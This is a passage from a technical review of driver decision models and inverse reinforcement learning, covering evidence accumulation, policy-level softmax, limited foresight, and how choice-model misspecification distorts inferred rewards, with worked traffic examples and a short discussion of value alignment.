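*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply accumulation models to traffic. Several comparisons suggest that these models describe the timing of responses better than a fixed delay or a threshold on what the driver sees at that instant. For example, Durrani and Lee (2023) found that an accumulation model predicted the response times of drivers following another car better than a threshold model did on held-out data.

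Accumulation models have had mixed results against other rival models. When Xue and colleagues (2018) modelled braking, an ordinary statistical regression outperformed the accumulation model. To model pedestrians crossing in front of a car, Tian and colleagues (2025) reused an existing accumulation model without refitting it. It matched fewer conditions than a discrete-choice model with a perceptual threshold.

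There is also little agreement on what the models should contain. For left turns, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2024) could explain choices with fixed boundaries, but needed shrinking ones to explain response times. In a second experiment, where the oncoming car sped up or slowed down, shrinking boundaries did not help, but a starting point closer to the decision to go did. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that drivers approaching yellow lights needed the least evidence when their time to the stop line was intermediate, a U-shaped pattern that the usual shrinking boundaries can't produce.

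Bontje and colleagues point out that most of the publications that estimated parameters pooled data across participants, and most did not test the model beyond the data used to fit it. Pooling hides differences between drivers in these models, as it does in a softmax. The field is also small, and 23 of the 28 publications share at least one author with the review.

A model can use both accumulation and rewards. In Markkula and colleagues' 2023 model of drivers and pedestrians who react to each other, the accumulated evidence is the value of each action, averaged over what the other person is likely to do. When they removed parts of the model one at a time, only the versions with both accumulation and Bayesian perception reproduced the two peaks in crossing times. Schumann and colleagues' 2026 model of collision avoidance also combines accumulation with values. Without accumulation, its simulated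 drivers responded much faster than real ones. The full model largely matched data from a new intersection without further tuning, although the researchers had set its parameters by hand.

### Mistakes that repeat

People also tend to repeat their mistakes. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. If the reward depends only on the length of the route, the ordinary softmax gives the shortest route the same high probability on the fifth day as on the first. A running estimate of β would fall, but even at β = 0 the model would give the longer route no more probability than any other.

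They apply the softmax to whole policies instead of single choices or trajectories. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of every action in every situation. The probability that a person follows it is

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average. Each action the person takes is then evidence about which policy they follow.

Suppose going is worth one point more than yielding at a certain kind of merge, and a driver can follow only two policies, going 90 per cent of the time or yielding 90 per cent of the time. The policies' average rewards differ by 0.8 points per merge. If β = 1 and J is the average reward per merge, the driver initially has a 31 per cent chance of being a habitual yielder and a 35 per cent chance of yielding at the first merge. The chance of yielding again rises to 74 per cent after one yield and 90 per cent after four.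 Under the ordinary softmax, the chance of yielding stays at 27 per cent. These figures assume that the driver's reward is known.

Real policies cover too many situations to list. Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the current situation and a set of 1,000 random numbers, with each set producing a different policy. The training rewards policies that score well and variety among them. A second network learns from 50,000 simulated episodes to predict a person's next action from everything they have done so far. This requires no human data if the reward is known, but it takes about 50 million simulated steps for each environment.

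Laidlaw and Dragan ran their tests on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup, and not on driving data. The recordings covered three kitchen layouts. The ordinary softmax predicted the players' actions no better than chance. With less than three minutes of data on each person, the policy distribution predicted them almost as well as a network trained to imitate other human players.

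The contrast is weaker than it looks. Most recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing. With those removed, the ordinary softmax predicted better, although still worse than the policy distribution. Laidlaw and Dragan also did not fit β to the human players. They set it to 10 for both models because lower values produced players who scored almost nothing. A lower β might have helped the ordinary softmax.

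Following another car along a motorway might reveal enough of its driver's choices to identify a habit, but a merge is probably too short to do so.

### Looking only a few seconds ahead

A driver who doesn't look far enough ahead will make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* replaces this with several policies that share one reward function but add it up over different lengths of time. A separate program learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation. This changes how the model calculates values but keeps noisy choice.

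The tests simulated highway overtaking and pedestrian crossing, with about 50 people in each. The table shows how often people took each model's most probable action, in episodes not used for training.

| Model | Overtaking | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 62.9% | 54.9% |
| One limited distance | 65.4% | 61.0% |
| Mixture fixed within each episode | 67.5% | 61.7% |
| Mixture that varies with the situation | 71.8% | 64.7% |
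| Direct imitation, no reward | 79.4% | 68.9% |

The gain over standard IRL may come partly from the policy weights, which the program fits directly to people's actions. Comparing the two mixtures is fairer, since they have the same number of parameters and take the same computation to train. In that comparison, letting foresight vary with the situation added 4.3 percentage points for overtaking and 3.0 for crossing.

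Direct imitation still predicted best, though a simple rule based on time to collision matched it in the overtaking task, at 79.4 per cent. The limited-foresight model takes 4.0 to 4.4 times as much computing time per training round as standard IRL. Its account of individual drivers is also unstable. When the researchers repeated the training, they got quite different results for how much a driver's foresight changes near the car ahead.

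## What happens to the inferred reward when the choice model is wrong?

A model can predict a driver well and still be wrong about what the driver wants. Suppose a driver gains 1 point by taking a gap, believes that doing so carries a 1 per cent risk of a crash, and is indifferent between going and yielding. The driver's penalty for a crash must then be 100 points, since 1 per cent of 100 is 1. But the true risk is 10 per cent. An observer who assumes that the driver knows this will infer a penalty of only 10 points and conclude that the driver cares little about safety, when the driver actually cares a great deal but has misjudged the risk.

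More recordings may not reveal the mistake. If the driver underestimates every risk tenfold, a crash cost of 10 with the true risks predicts the same choices at every gap as a cost of 100 with the driver's beliefs. The predictions differ only when the driver's beliefs change. If a warning system showed the driver that a gap's true crash risk was 10%, going would be worth 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9 points. With β = 1, the driver would then take about one such gap in 8,000, while the observer would still predict one in two.

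*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes using an inferred reward to imitate behaviour, where it only has to help reproduce that behaviour, from using it to learn what someone wants, where it has to be correct. An automated car driving for this person with the inferred crash cost of 10 would take a gap worth 1 point at a true crash risk of 5 per cent, which the driver would firmly reject if they knew the risk.

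The observer's mistake is a case of misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed choice model and how people actually choose. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) points out that IRL normally assumes people act near-optimally given the true dynamics, meaning the real probabilities of what follows each action. Real drivers depart from the softmax in other ways too, so in practice it matters how much a given error in the choice model distorts the inferred reward.

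### Errors that the softmax tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this question for an observer with unlimited data. Their weaker standard of success requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

If the inferred reward only has to favour the best actions, the Boltzmann model works for any driver who takes those actions most often and gives every action some probability. Suppose going is worth 1 point more than yielding, but the driver goes 60 per cent of the time instead of the 73 per cent that the softmax predicts at β = 1. The observer infers an advantage of 0.41 points, which is too small but still favours going. The model fails for people like those in the yellow-light survey, most of whom stopped even when accelerating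 had the higher expected reward. From their choices, the observer would wrongly infer that stopping was better.

By the stronger standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong value of β, which rescales the reward without changing any ranking. This holds only if drivers have the same β everywhere. If they have β = 3 at intersections and β = 1 at merges, an observer who assumes β = 1 throughout will infer reward differences at intersections that are three times their true size.

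A model in which drivers always act optimally allows for no mistakes. If a driver usually goes at a certain gap but occasionally yields, the model implies that the driver is indifferent between going and yielding at that gap, so a few mistakes are enough to change the inferred reward.

Maximum causal entropy, which many driving studies use, comes somewhere in between. Its difference from the Boltzmann model can be enough to reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a driver chooses between a road with one continuation and a road that splits into two, each 0.3 points worse than the first road. Causal entropy adds log 2, or 0.69, to the value of the second road, so the driver takes it 60 per cent of the time. Skalse and Abate's Boltzmann model values each road by its best continuation, so an observer using it would infer that the second road is 0.39 points better, when it is 0.3 points worse.

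### A slightly wrong discount factor

With any of these models, a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics can make the inferred reward fail even the weaker standard. The proof uses reward shaping, which moves reward from one moment to another without changing behaviour.

In the earlier ramp example, reward A gives −1 for accelerating to draw level with the main-road car, 2 for then going ahead and 1 for easing off instead. Shaping this reward with Φ = 100 for being level and γ = 0.9 adds 90 points when the driver draws level and subtracts 100 when the driver leaves that position. The table shows the total value of accelerating and then going ahead.

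| Reward | Accelerate | Go, once level | Total at γ = 0.9 | Total at γ = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| A after shaping | 89 | −98 | 0.80 | 1.78 |

Two drivers with γ = 0.9, one with reward A and the other with its shaped version, behave identically, so an observer has to infer the same reward for both. Easing off is worth 1 point. At γ = 0.89, that is more than accelerating is worth under reward A, but not under the shaped version. An observer who assumes γ = 0.89 must therefore be wrong about at least one of the drivers. A smaller error in γ would need a larger Φ to have this effect, but the proof puts no limit on Φ.

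Wrong dynamics have a similar effect, because different rewards for an action's possible outcomes can give the same expected reward. In the crash example, passing safely is worth 1 point and crashing is worth 1 − 100 = −99. If both numbers are multiplied by any k, even a negative one, a driver who believes the risk is 1 per cent is still indifferent. At a believed risk of 10 per cent, going is worth −9k, which deters an ordinary driver with k = 1 but attracts a driver with k = −1, who prefers crashing to passing safely. The observer avoided this ambiguity only by already knowing that the gap was worth 1 point.

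A nearly correct discount factor (γ) and nearly correct dynamics don't guarantee a similar reward, although Skalse and Abate presumed in the 2023 paper that they would lead to one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards after removing differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, including scale. A distance of 0 means the same ranking, 1 means the opposite ranking, and about 0.5 means the rewards are almost unrelated. They prove that no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed if γ or the dynamics are wrong, however small the error.

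The ramp example helps to explain the figure of 0.5. Shaping with a huge positive Φ and shaping with a huge negative Φ lead to the same behaviour at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.89, all that matters is drawing level under one reward and avoiding it under the other, so the distance between the two rewards is close to 1. Any single reward that the observer infers must therefore be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them.

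Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny changes in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. If one driver goes 50.5 per cent of the time and another 49.5 per cent, the softmax gives them opposite preferences. The reversal is usually minor, because at β = 1 each preference is a reward difference of only 0.02 points. But if the drivers are so erratic that β is 0.001, the same percentages correspond to a difference of 20 points.

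These are worst-case results, so one pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. A driver who gains 89 points by accelerating and loses 98 by merging is hardly plausible. With Φ = 2, as in the earlier reward B, the error in γ would change the value of accelerating by only 0.02 points. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the restricted set must still contain the true reward. Rewards built from a short list of driving features may not include it.

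### When better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they first prove a negative result. When actions are continuous, an observer's model can be almost exactly right for every reward and still lead to a very large error in the inferred weights.

Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown reward weight determines whether high or low numbers are better. People who prefer low numbers also have a bias toward a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that they hardly ever choose a number in it, so a model that leaves out the bias is almost correct. But if the only recorded choice falls in that interval, the observer infers a preference for high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely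 in practice, because the bias has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions.

They then give a condition under which the error stays bounded. Let d be the distance between the true and inferred weights, and K the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and those that the observer's model predicts from the true weights. If the log probability of every action curves downwards by at least c as the weights change, then on average

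d² ≤ 2K/c

With plenty of data, the inferred weights are those that fit best, and moving a distance d away from them worsens the fit by at least cd²/2. The true weights are a distance d away but fit at most K worse, so cd²/2 cannot exceed K.

For a single softmax choice between two options that differ by 1 in one feature, the curvature is P(1 − P), where P is the probability of going. The curvature is 0.25 when the choice is even and about 0.01 when the driver goes 99 per cent of the time, so the factor 2/c rises from 8 to about 200. The bound is therefore weakest where drivers nearly always do the same thing. The condition can also fail altogether, as in a small navigation problem from Hong and colleagues where an action is best at low and high values of a weight but not in between.

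They also derive limits on K for particular biases. If the person's discount factor is γ and the observer assumes γ′, then

K ≤ 2nR · |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

where n is the number of actions and R is the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit is 9.1. Even with c = 0.25, this allows a squared error of 73 in the weights. The guarantee is finite, but too loose to be much use to someone fitting driving data. For rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of trajectories, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) likewise derives an explicit error term for inaccurate dynamics.

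The crash example doesn't contradict the bound, because the observer's model is badly wrong by this measure. Given the true crash cost of 100, the model predicts that the driver will take one gap in 8,000, but the driver takes half of them, so K is about 3.8. But the observer can't calculate K without knowing the true cost. The observer can only check the model's fit at the inferred cost of 10, where it is perfect.

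In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the choice model improved. They simulated people who underestimated how often their movements would go wrong, people who were short-sighted and people who were still learning a task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the observer had to infer where the pad was. The players often crashed before they moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed near-optimal play would put the pad in the wrong place.

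To simulate a gradually improving model, the researchers blended near-optimal play with a program trained to imitate the ten players. The inferred position became more accurate as they included more of the imitation. This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because there was only one unknown number to infer and the blend moved straight towards the correct model. A researcher who adds one bias to a driver model may move it further from the correct one if the model still omits another bias that offsets the first.

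Skalse and Abate criticise the assumptions behind Hong and colleagues' bound. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which excludes the shaped rewards that cause the problem with discount factors. They also measure error by the plain distance between weights. Doubling every weight can produce a large distance without changing any ranking, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together even though they rank everything in opposite orders. A driving model with a few weights and varied recordings may satisfy the uniqueness assumption, but its weights still need a fixed scale before the distance is very informative.

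### Biases that reveal more

Errors in human judgement can make preferences easier to learn. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several kinds of bias, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. When the observer knew the exact bias, most kinds had some strength at which the biased behaviour revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did.

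An observer who knows β can infer how much better one option is than another from a softmax driver's choices, but not from a perfectly rational driver's.

Chan and colleagues also simulated a car moving into a lane that already contained two slower cars. The driver gave one of four possible weights to keeping up speed, and planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, each lasting 0.1 seconds. The observer knew the number of steps and had to infer the weight. In the table, log loss is the average of −log of the probability the observer gave to the true weight. Lower is better, and giving all four weights equal probability scores 1.386. The last column comes from a separate test with Levine and Koltun's method, where a similarity of 1 means the recovered weights are all in the right proportions.

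| Planning horizon | Log loss | Similarity to true weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 s | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 0.7 s | 1.383 | 0.350 |

Drivers with the longest horizon merged between the two cars in much the same way whatever their speed weight, so the observer learned almost nothing about that weight. With the shorter horizons, drivers who cared most about speed left the road to overtake, so the observer could identify them. The similarity scores overstate how well the program recovers the weights, because it started its search from the true ones. All three horizons are also very short for real driving, so the comparison is between more and less short-sighted drivers rather than between a biased driver and a rational one.

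In small random environments, wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice harmed the inference far more than the biases themselves did when the observer knew about them. The observer's estimate of the reward could even be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. For example, a short-sighted driver might stay behind a truck because they don't plan far enough ahead to take the benefit of overtaking into account. An observer that assumes Boltzmann choice would conclude that the driver doesn't care much about speed. The wrong assumption also made the inference considerably worse in the car simulation.

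Part of the harm may come from the observer's overconfidence. In the random environments, Chan and colleagues fixed the observer's β at 10, which makes unexpected actions strong evidence about the reward. At β = 0, the observer would keep its initial probabilities whatever actions it saw. An observer that also estimated β, as Fisac and colleagues' robot does, could draw weaker conclusions when its predictions were poor.

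An observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice. Treating a cut-off in planning as steep discounting, or the reverse, also helped. The observer in the random environments only had to choose among 64 moderate rewards, none of which resembled the ramp reward shaped with Φ = 100. This may explain why these findings seem to conflict with Skalse and Abate's result on discount factors.

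These observers were told what kind of bias to expect, but nobody can tell an observer this about a driver in a traffic recording. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether a person's bias can be identified from their behaviour. Biases also change with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that even models of imperfect people have usually assumed a fixed policy, which is a poor description of someone who has just learned to drive.

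### Can AI systems learn human values this way?

Hong and colleagues' larger concern is value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. The two groups draw different conclusions about it. Skalse and Abate think it may be prohibitively difficult to guarantee accurate inferences about preferences from real behaviour. They recommend examining learned rewards carefully, combining them with other kinds of data, and planning in ways that allow for errors in the reward.

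Hong and colleagues expect better models of people to produce better inferred rewards, but warn that relying on their bound when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophic errors that nobody notices. Chan and colleagues, the most optimistic, argue that learning how people are irrational is probably easier than making them rational. They even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, which for driving would have to be done in a simulator.

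The pessimistic results concern guarantees, while most of the optimistic evidence concerns typical cases in small simulations, so both can be right. For a system that acts on people's values, the lack of a guarantee is the more serious problem, because a good fit to past behaviour can hide a large error that more data of the same kind won't fix. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more reassuring result for people who behave as the model would predict under a slightly different reward, but some bias remains however many demonstrations the observer collects. In the crash example, that different reward has a crash penalty of 10 instead of 100, so the bias is large.

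To tell whether drivers misjudge risk or care little about safety, researchers could ask them how risky they think each gap in traffic is, or show them the true risk in a simulator and see who still takes the gap.
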